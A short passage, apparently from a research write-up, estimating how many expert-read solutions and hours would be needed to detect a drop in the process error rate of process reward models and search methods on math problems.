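To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the process error rate from 20% to 15%, the experts would need to read about 900 winning solutions with right answers for each PRM and search method. That would take 150 hours at ten minutes per solution, or 2,250 hours at the two and a half hours per solution that *Hard2Verify* needed for recent olympiad problems. It would take less time where two PRMs pick the same solution.
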